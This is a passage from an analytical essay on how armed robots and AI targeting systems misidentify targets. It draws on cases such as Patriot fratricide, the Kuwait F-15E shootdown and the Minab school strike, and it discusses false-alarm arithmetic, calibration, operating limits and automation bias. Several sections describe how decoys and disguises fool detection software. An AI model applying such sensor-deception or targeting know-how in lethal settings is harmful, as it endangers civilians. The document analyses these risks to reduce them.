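If each of the five steps comes out right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five come out right 0.95^5 = 77% of the time. In practice the errors are linked. Mud on the camera window spoils several steps at once, and an early mistake affects the later ones. An operator whose screen already labels a group as a mortar team will probably take a man crouching beside a drainpipe for a member of the team.

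The later steps also need a more detailed picture. In 1958 John Johnson, an engineer working for the US Army, measured how much detail people need to make out an object. In today's terms, they need about two pixels across its narrow side to notice it, eight to recognise what kind of thing it is and 13 to identify the exact type. These figures give them a 50% chance of success. Suppose the example robot's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. Someone half a metre wide then fills two pixels at about 420 metres, eight at 100 metres and 13 at 65 metres. The machine gun has a much longer range. A zoom lens that covers six degrees increases the 13-pixel distance to about 700 metres, but at 300 metres the operator sees a strip 31 metres wide and may miss children behind a wall just outside it.

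Even a very sharp image cannot show what a person intends. On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul tracked a white car accurately for about eight hours but misjudged what its driver was doing. They mistook the driver, an aid worker, for a bomber, and the water containers in his car for explosives. Their missile killed ten civilians (Associated Press, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026).

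### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

Software that learns from examples works best on images like those it was trained on. War creates many differences between the training conditions and those the robot meets, a problem called distribution shift. Snow falls, shelling flattens houses, and soldiers weld cages onto their tanks. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, add that uniforms and even legal definitions can change during a conflict, so labels that were correct in training can become wrong. They give no measurements of these effects, and few are public.

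The best-known accuracy figures are for Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in satellite pictures and other intelligence. According to Military Times, which cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what current software can do. They also don't separate missed targets from false alarms, which have different consequences for people who might be shot.

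In 2021, an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program had learned from slanting views of a single missile, and the Air Force then gave it views of several missiles from almost overhead. The false confidence is more dangerous than the low accuracy, because an operator who trusts a 90% rating expects one mistake in ten identifications and here would have got seven or eight.

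An enemy can create a distribution shift on purpose. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of their rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Paul Scharre describes a simpler deception in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA engineers spent six days training a robot's camera software on Marines walking, then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, although even a child would have noticed the box because boxes don't normally move by themselves.

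Developers could easily add the Marines' tricks to the training pictures, but the next group would think of other tricks. A test against known disguises therefore measures the detection rate only for those disguises.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose the example robot's camera passes 1,000 objects on a mission, of which ten are targets. The software finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else:

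true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 990 × 0.02 = 19.8

Across 1,000 objects, the operator gets about 29 alarms, and only 32% of them (9.5 of 29.3) are right. The supplier could truthfully advertise this software as 98% accurate, because it handles 980 of the objects correctly. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, because only 10 of the objects warrant one.

The same software gives very different results in different places:

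| Targets among 1,000 objects | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (an enemy trench line) | 285 | 14 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| 1 (a village behind the front) | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

An army that tests its robot on a range full of target vehicles will get results close to those in the first row of the table, but may then use the robot in conditions like those in the last row. If ten of 1,000 objects are targets, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% for nine in ten alarms to be correct.

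The enemy can also use decoys to lower the share of alarms that are correct. If 20 decoys trigger alarms as often as real targets do, they add 19 false alarms and reduce that share from 32% to 20%. An operator who has dismissed two out of three alarms all morning may dismiss a real one in the afternoon. Another operator, short of time, may stop checking and approve them all.

### Patriot in 2003, Tower 22 and Kuwait

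The problem of rare targets is extreme for air defence crews, because most of what flies over them is usually friendly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's software sorts radar tracks into types such as aircraft and missiles, and the crew can let the system fire automatically or approve each launch.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found several causes. Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were very broad. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so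 its operators lacked wider information about friendly flights. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them little about spotting false alarms. Ten days later, Patriot operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report published in 2005. It found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software. It also counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 friendly flights. Two losses in 41,000 flights is a tiny error rate, but because there were so few missiles, about two of every 11 targets Patriot engaged were friendly. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles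 alongside the nine real ones, though not every flight came within a battery's range.

On 28 January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. At first the defenders seemed to have made the opposite mistake, taking an enemy for a friend. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two officials who said that nobody had tried to shoot the attacker down because an American drone was returning at the same time. Within days, press reports of an early military assessment said that the base had probably never detected the drone, because it flew so low. If so, a better way of recognising friendly drones would not have helped the soldiers, who had no warning.

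On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean missiles fired from the ground. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* discussed the training Americans give allies who buy the Patriot missile system.

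Suspicion then moved to a crewed aircraft. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. A video that TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* considers probably genuine indicates the aircraft were within sight of each other. If so, a human pilot misidentified the F-15Es in clear daylight, at a range where they are hard to mistake for Iranian aircraft.

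In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot said that pilots normally start by sending a signal, which the other aircraft's transponder should answer with a friendly code. If no answer comes, the pilot has to identify the aircraft by eye before shooting. It was unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Kuwait's forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. No final finding seems to be public, so the Kuwaiti pilot's role remains a well-supported suspicion.

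Expectation probably contributed to the mistakes in both 2003 and 2026. A crew waiting for missiles mistook what it saw for one, and a pilot hunting drones may have mistaken a friendly target for an enemy. A robot can make a similar mistake for a different reason if its software learned mostly from pictures of enemy equipment and had few chances to learn what friendly equipment looks like.

### Old target data at Minab

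On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, and the local prosecutor later reported 156.

The school was hit because of outdated target data, not because a robot misread it. The weapon was apparently a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to coordinates that people give it, and it seems to have hit them accurately. The coordinates came from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the building as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which it had once been. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, satellite pictures show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the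 base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field was also visible on the asphalt.

An official told Associated Press that at least one American analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the people who develop targets never learned of it. In a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July, senators cite press reports that the analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the targeting database, and that some American target data in Syria were 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s.

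Planners could estimate how quickly target data go out of date. If one site in 100 changes its use each year, about 7% of the entries in a target list will be wrong after seven years. American forces carried out 2,000 strikes in the first days of the war, so even an error rate of 1% would have meant 20 strikes on the wrong targets.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts telling users to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and that two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike. The sources are anonymous, but their accounts fit the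 other evidence. Wes Bryant, who used to assess civilian harm at the Pentagon, told Associated Press that the military's no-strike list was also known to be out of date, and that staff cuts had stopped updates to it.

Many people at first blamed AI for the strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who had built the target list over many years. Officials also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article in the Oman Observer. But heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes reports that Maven took the wrong label from the database.

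These accounts are compatible. People made the mistake and left it in the database, and Maven may then have passed it on in a form that looked freshly checked. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. That is true of a program told to search, or to compare new satellite pictures with old ones. But a program that takes its labels from the database will repeat its mistakes, and so will an armed robot that carries a copy of the database.

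An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike in April, but Central Command did not release it. Cohen's sources say that by early July nobody had ordered the usual full review of the intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation had replaced that review, and that failures going back years had caused the delay. In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported that US officials had known within hours that their own forces were responsible. PressTV is Iranian state television, but its claim roughly matches what an American official told Associated Press. No final report seems to have been made public by the start of December.

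### Distinction, surrender and the wounded

The last step of situation assessment is a legal judgement. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. Just Security's analysis points out that a building counts as a military objective only "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so its use in 2013 does not settle the question. If there is doubt about a place such as a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. The attacker must also do everything feasible to check that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab violated this last duty. That seems right, since the building was a fixed target and the Americans had years to check it again.

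People are harder to judge than buildings because their status can change in a second. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. An enemy soldier who runs away without surrendering remains a lawful target. To apply the rule, the robot or its operator has to tell a man who is surrendering from one who is retreating, and a man too badly hurt to fight from one lying still behind a rifle, even though a thermal camera may show all of them as pale shapes on dark ground.

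When the three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, its operator carried out the last two steps. Using the robot let the operator stay far enough away to wait and see what the men would do.

Surrendering to a robot is difficult. A soldier surrendering to another soldier can shout and see whether the other man lowers his weapon, but one surrendering to the example robot can't tell whether its operator has seen his raised hands or the link has dropped. At 300 metres, a raised arm is about half a pixel wide in the image from the robot's ordinary camera. Since 2022 Ukraine has published instructions on how to surrender to a drone, which help because an agreed signal is easier to recognise than an improvised one. But a frightened or wounded man may not know the signal, and the law protects him equally if he makes his intention clear in some other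 way. Some soldiers also fake surrender to attack, which is a war crime and makes operators slower to believe genuine surrenders.

### Whether machines can make these judgements

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, set out three objections in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). Machines lack sensors good enough to separate fighters from civilians. Nobody has a definition of "civilian" precise enough to write as a program. Machines also lack the common sense to understand a situation, even when their sensors capture it clearly.

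The objection about sensors still partly holds in bad weather and at long range, but the limit is not permanent. The problem of definition now lies with the people who label the examples a program learns from. They need a written definition even though the program doesn't, and they disagree about cases such as a farmer who carries ammunition for one afternoon. The objection about common sense has weakened the most. Current AI models can describe what is happening in a photograph and explain the law on surrender, which no program could do in 2012. But there is no published evidence that they can do this reliably on a small computer aboard a moving robot, with smoke in the picture and an enemy trying to deceive them.

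Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, makes a narrower argument in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). He accepts that an army may ethically use some autonomous weapons that can't recognise surrender, provided their targets have only a short time to surrender between launch and impact, since nobody can surrender to an artillery shell either. He objects to weapons that search or wait for a long time. His objection wouldn't apply to an attack drone in the last 20 seconds of its flight, but it would apply to the example robot, which might watch a path for hours, if that robot chose its own targets.

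Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger or fear. It also would not distort new information to fit what it expects, a human error that Arkin believes contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His conditions were that the robots should do narrow tasks alongside soldiers and that a separate program, the "ethical governor", should block any attack that breaks the rules.

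Arkin is right that a machine can risk waiting, but a remote operator is just as safe and can wait too. This advantage comes from taking the crew out of the vehicle and doesn't require autonomy. His point about expectations looks weaker after the Air Force test of 2021, in which a program reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. Like the example robot's runtime monitor, the ethical governor can apply its rules only to the description it receives. If the camera software describes a farmer as a fighter, those rules will allow the robot to shoot him.

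Lin and colleagues, following Arkin, ask only that a robot do better than people, particularly in avoiding war crimes, and they think this "appears to be a low standard to satisfy". They allow that obeying the laws of war may be harder to program than it sounds, and that a robot might have to behave well only in the specific situations in which an army uses it. The mistakes in Kabul, Kuwait and Minab support their low opinion of human judgement. None of the three seems to have come from anger, which suggests that reducing anger would not be enough.

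The weapons now in use avoid most of the dispute because they make few judgements. The Russian Molniya drones that had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks attacked a shape, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they assessed who was standing beside it. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Limiting a robot to specific situations, as Lin and colleagues suggest, makes most sense when those situations make the judgement easy. A gun that shoots only at rockets falling towards its own base rarely has to consider surrender, and friendly aircraft seldom fly like rockets. The Tornado's crew died, however, because their aircraft briefly seemed to be flying like a missile. In a village, a robot would have to get all five steps right, and almost none of the people it saw would be real targets.

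## Reducing and limiting misreadings

The easiest way to prevent misreadings is to keep the robot out of situations where they are likely. An army should therefore set operating limits before it chooses sensors or trains operators. These limits specify the places, times, weather, targets and tasks for which the robot has been shown to work.

### Operating limits

Khlaaf borrows the idea from engineers of self-driving cars, who call such limits an operational design domain. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in heavy rain. Wood and colleagues likewise argue that whether an army may use a weapon usually depends more on the context and limits of its use than on the weapon itself. The example robot's camera software fits this view, since 95% of its alarms were right along a trench line but only 5% were right in a village.

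Limits for that software might look like this:

| Limit | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Four square kilometres around a mapped trench line | Real targets are common there |
| Time | Daylight, within six hours of the last survey flight | The army still knows roughly who is present |
| Weather | No snow or fog | The software learned from clear pictures of bare ground |
| Range | 350 metres, through the zoom lens | Someone half a metre wide fills about 26 pixels |
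| Target type | Three models of armoured vehicle | The developers tested the software on these |

The robot can enforce most of these limits itself by not marking targets outside the area or after dark. If a limit exists only in the manual, tired soldiers have to remember it.

Limits on time, place and target type work in different ways. Suppose the 1,000 objects in the earlier example pass the camera at a steady rate over six hours. If the army lets the software mark targets for only one hour, false alarms fall from about 20 to about three, but the software finds fewer than two of the ten targets, and the share of alarms that are right stays at 32%. Limits on place and target type can raise that share. A time limit is still useful because the scene changes. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, describes an "envelope" of time and space in which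 a weapon senses and applies force without a person. A larger envelope leaves more room for events the commander did not foresee.

### Keeping target data current

A robot that attacks targets from a list needs a current list. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war. Suppose again that one site in 100 changes its use each year. On a list of that length, about 880 entries would be wrong if analysts had last checked them seven years earlier, compared with about 11 if they had checked every entry 30 days earlier.

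Checking the targets by hand is feasible. At half an hour each, 13,000 targets would take 6,500 hours, or about 17 analysts working ten-hour days for 38 days. Half an hour is a guess, but even at two hours each, fewer than 70 analysts could finish in the same period.

Each entry should have an expiry date, and the software should remove expired entries from the list of available targets instead of showing a warning, which a commander in a hurry can ignore. Renewing an entry must require new evidence, because an analyst who only approves the old label again gives it a fresh date without making it more accurate. Mobile targets need much earlier expiry dates, since a truck at 40 km/h can be almost seven kilometres away after ten minutes.

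### A second sensor

The example robot's camera software raises 9.5 true alarms and about 20 false ones. Suppose the designer adds a thermal camera with its own software, equally good, and the robot marks an object only when both agree. If their mistakes are independent, the results are

false alarms = 990 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.4

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.0.

Nearly all the false alarms disappear, half a target is lost on average, and 96% of the remaining alarms are correct. But this assumes that the two systems make errors independently, which is optimistic. Both cameras might look through the same muddy window, and both programs might have learned from pictures that the same people labelled.

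| Second sensor | False alarms left |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Same quality, independent | 0.4 |
| Same quality, repeats half of the first sensor's mistakes | 10 |
| One-tenth as many mistakes of its own, but repeats half of the first sensor's | 10 |

Once a second sensor repeats half of the first one's mistakes, improving it in other ways barely helps. The money is better spent on a sensor that fails for different reasons, such as a radar or a microphone.

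An enemy will look for whatever fools both sensors. If the 20 decoys in the earlier example are cold plywood guns, the ordinary camera mistakes 19 of them for real ones, but the thermal camera accepts only about 2% of those 19, for an average of 0.4 false alarms. If the enemy puts a small stove inside each decoy and the thermal camera accepts 95%, the average rises to about 18. So an army learns more from testing its sensors together against good decoys than from testing each one separately. It can also run both on the same recordings and count the mistakes they share.

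Where a miss is worse than a false alarm, letting either sensor raise the alarm is a better rule than requiring both to agree. The pair then finds 99.75% of targets but produces about 39 false alarms. That may suit a siren that sends soldiers into a shelter, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes of their time.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

Most recognition software gives each object a score between 0 and 1. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 80 of every 100 objects with a score of 0.8 are real targets. Engineers check this by grouping labelled test pictures by score and counting the targets in each group.

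They can often correct an overconfident program with a single number. The program first calculates a raw score z, which it converts into a probability p with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)).

Before calibration, T is 1, and a raw score of 2.2 becomes a probability of 0.90. If only about 75% of objects with that score turn out to be targets, setting T to 2 lowers the probability to 0.75. The engineers choose the T that fits best across all the test pictures.

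Someone then has to decide what score is high enough. Let W be the harm of a wrongful attack and M the harm of missing a real target. Attacking an object that is a target with probability p has an expected harm of (1 − p)W, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of pM. Attacking is the lesser harm only if

p > W / (W + M).

In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) use the same rule to label objects on a simulated radar screen. They give a false alarm a weight of 8 and a miss a weight of 12, which sets the threshold at 0.4, so an object can be labelled hostile even when it is probably harmless. That is tolerable for a label that somebody will check, but not for a decision to fire. If a commander considers killing a bystander 99 times as bad as missing a fighter, the threshold is 0.99. Testing cannot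 determine these weights, so the commander has to choose them and write them down.

If the raw scores of targets and of other objects form two bell curves of equal width, the trade-off for the example robot might look like this.

| Threshold | Targets found, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 99 |
| As before | 9.5 | 20 |
| High | 8.7 | 5 |
| Very high | 7.3 | 1 |

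The designer can also use two thresholds. The software marks objects above the upper one, ignores those below the lower one and abstains in between, asking for a closer look or referring the object to a person. Kaza and colleagues tested ways to choose which objects to refer. Their software alone found 81% of hostile objects and wrongly labelled 18% of the others. In an experiment with 14 participants, the total penalty for mistakes was clearly lower when the software referred the objects for which it expected a person to help most than when it referred objects at random. In simulations, the reduction was at least 15%. The method relies on the software's own probabilities, so it works only if they are calibrated.

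### Unfamiliar conditions

Calibration can fail in a new place if targets are rarer there, even if every object looks just as it did in training. Suppose engineers calibrated the software on a range where 30% of objects were targets, and it gives an object a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The starting odds on the range were 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43, so the picture raised them by a factor of 21. In a village where one object in 1,000 is a target, the same picture raises the odds from about 0.001 to about 0.021. The software still displays 90%, but the chance that the object is a target is about 2%.

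Engineers can correct this if they know how rare targets are in the new place. Changes in appearance are harder to correct. Engineers chose T to fit old pictures, and no single number can correct the score of a snow-covered tractor if the software wasn't trained on pictures of one. The overconfident Air Force program of 2021 failed in this way. Only newly labelled pictures from the new place can show how far off the scores are, and the robot may have moved elsewhere by the time an army has collected them.

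A separate check can at least detect that an object is unfamiliar. One method compares the features that the software extracts from a picture with those of its training pictures, and warns if they differ greatly. Another trains several networks separately and warns if they strongly disagree. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 objects are of unfamiliar kinds and the software wrongly marks 30 of them. A check that catches 80% of unfamiliar objects leaves six of those false marks. If it also flags 5% of the 900 familiar objects, 45 of them get an unnecessary second look.

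Such checks are weak against deception. A good plywood gun fools the robot because it closely resembles the training pictures, and for the same reason it triggers no warning.

The robot can also monitor its alarm rate. In the earlier example, it should raise about five alarms an hour. If alarms arrive independently, 15 or more in one hour should happen by chance only about once in 4,400 hours. After such an hour, conditions have probably changed, and the software should stop marking targets until somebody has looked at the pictures.

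### Confirmation by a person

The operator is in effect one more sensor. If the operator rejects 80% of the 20 false alarms, four remain. An overloaded operator who rejects only 30% leaves 14. Even if both approve every real target, the share of confirmed marks that are correct is 70% for the first operator and 40% for the second.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, partly determines which of these operators an army gets. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a great deal of it. In the first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of pictures marked with enemy or ally symbols and had to remember which symbol one of them had carried. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.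 But the participants were not soldiers, the task tested memory more than recognition, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right.

Future officers did better in a different test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. The advice was wrong in only about half the trials, and in those the rates were about 8% and 18%.

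The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although its advice was no more accurate. A supplier's label can therefore affect what an operator approves. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which people already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change.

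The largest military experiment found distrust of the machine instead of bias toward it. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions with a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. This is good evidence that soldiers don't defer to a machine simply because it is a machine, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because the experiment compared trust in the system with trust in human officers, who also make mistakes.

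Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues note that the combat system of the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, and that the crew rejected the identification.

The type of task may explain much of the disagreement between experiments on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine experiments that found the bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did something close to their real work, and several of the strongest results came from paid online volunteers with little reason to be careful. People also rely on the machine most when they are unsure. In Holbrook's experiment, participants who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence at 49% on average, and those who did not at 66%. Even a well-trained operator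 has good reason to be unsure when looking at a few grey pixels through smoke.

### Time pressure and workload

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person after seeing them for two, five or ten seconds. A simulated recognition system then gave its answer, which was right 92% of the time. The system's answers raised people's accuracy from 65% to 79%, still below the system's accuracy alone. People failed to correct most of its mistakes and overruled many of its correct answers. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33% of the cases where they had called their own answer a guess and in 7% of the cases where they had been definite.

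People changed their answers more often after two seconds than after ten (17.7% of trials versus 14.8%). When the system was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy by 44% after two seconds and 31% after ten. That difference could be chance, because each person saw only two wrong answers at each speed. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists also relied more on AI advice under time pressure, though their reliance rose only from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

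Whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision also matters. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two earlier experiments with apparently opposite results. When people saw the advice first, more time helped them to move away from wrong advice. When they decided first, more time made them readier to accept the advice. In both cases, people in a hurry stayed close to what came first, whether that was the advice or their own decision. These results favour showing the example robot's operator the plain picture and asking for an identification before the software's mark appears. This takes longer, which is acceptable for a supply vehicle but perhaps not for a crew with a minute to stop a missile.

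Workload has a similar effect to haste. Kaza and colleagues gave 18 people between six and 15 radar objects to classify in two minutes, using a decision rule that wrongly labels 4.6% of harmless objects. A simple model in which a person needs 12 seconds per object and guesses at any beyond the tenth came close to the results. With 15 objects, the model's error rate on harmless ones is about 20%. Part of that rise comes from the set-up, because the computer labelled unfinished objects at random, but an operator who runs out of time also has to deal with the remaining objects somehow.

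*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that, for each one-unit rise in workload, people were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. Operators find tiredness harder to notice in themselves than workload. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that tired operators searching for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms, and that automatic cues did not improve the performance of alert operators.

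The example robot raises about 29 alarms in six hours, or one every 12 minutes, and one operator can check each alarm properly at that rate. If the same operator has ten robots, an alarm arrives every 74 seconds on average, and several often arrive at once. The number of robots per operator is therefore an operating limit too, and the army should set it for the busiest ten minutes of a mission.

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a last-moment human override is the least reliable way to correct a machine's errors. The experiments mostly support this for hurried operators with no information of their own. An operator who can zoom in, ask a nearby patrol or wait is much more useful. Khlaaf complains that designers often put a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person is for, and the list of roles she uses includes "warm body". A usable specification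 would state what the operator must check, with which sensor and in how much time.

### Aiming only at weapons, or only in empty areas

Some proposals would limit robots to easier judgements instead of trying to make them better at judging. In the 2000s John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, suggested that armed robots should attack weapons and leave people to human soldiers. A tank is easier to recognise than a fighter in civilian clothes, and its crew can sometimes get out. The main concerns in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) are that machines that target people may choose civilians or soldiers who are out of the fight, and that targeting people this way may itself weaken the protection they have.

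Restricting the example robot's software to armoured vehicles would remove many false alarms. If 50 of the 990 harmless objects are tractors, harvesters and other things that look somewhat like tanks, and the software wrongly marks 10% of these, it would raise five false alarms instead of 20. But if only four of the ten targets are armoured vehicles, soldiers would have to deal with the other six.

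The proposal works badly for small weapons. A bullet aimed at a rifle will probably hit the person holding it, who may be a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep. Even a tank may contain a wounded crew or have children playing on it, and both armies may use the same model. The targeted objects may also be civilian, like the propane tanks that the drones had apparently learned to recognise. The proposal makes most sense for large, distinctive equipment away from houses.

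*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than the law does. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a machine that never errs. It is less persuasive against limiting the weapons to vehicle targets, because the law also requires feasible precautions, and this limit is often feasible.

Another proposal is to let robots choose targets only where there are no civilians. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* mentions systems now in development that let operators define the set of targets and a "kill box", an area in which the weapon may attack them. This can work well in open sea or empty desert, where most mistaken attacks would harm no one.

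On land, "empty" usually means someone believes the civilians have left. If 99% of a town's 2,000 people leave, 20 remain, and they are likely to be the old, the ill and those who care for them. A survey drone won't see people in cellars, and some residents who left may come back to feed their animals. Civilians who ignore an order to leave keep their legal protection. Enemy soldiers may also surrender inside the area, and friendly ones may enter it by mistake. An army that uses this limit should therefore let the permission expire after hours rather than weeks, and keep watching the roads in.

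### Signs that a limit is not working

The clearest sign that an operator isn't checking alarms properly is that they approve nearly all of them. Only about 9.5 of the example robot's 29 alarms are real, so an operator who approves 26 has approved at least 16 mistakes. Supervisors can see this from the log without knowing which alarms were false. They can also test operators much as airports test baggage screeners, by planting known false alarms during quiet periods, with the gun locked, and counting how many the operator rejects.

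The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants in Gaza. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like "a stamp of approval". Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* cites an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that the military selected over 30,000 targets and ignored a false positive rate of 10%. At that rate, about 3,000 people would have been wrongly marked.

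Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of officers deciding on targets in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the fault lay more with that threshold than with the operators. Logs of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected could settle much of this dispute.

Agreement between a person and a machine can also mislead. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that the Israeli military wants a "complete match" between the recommendations of Habsora, another of its systems, and those of a human analyst before a strike. This is a strong safeguard if the analyst works independently and uses other evidence, but if the analyst sees the machine's answer first, a high match rate may only show that the analyst copies it.

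A large number of targets is itself a reason for concern. American forces struck about 340 a day in Iran, and Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warned in Klare's article that approval could become a "mere formality". Many people shared the work, so the total doesn't prove that anyone hurried. Shereshevsky is more concerned about restraint. Human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, and an army may attack them simply because it can. As one remedy, he and Yuval Shany discuss allowing AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets. That would also give reviewers more time for each target.

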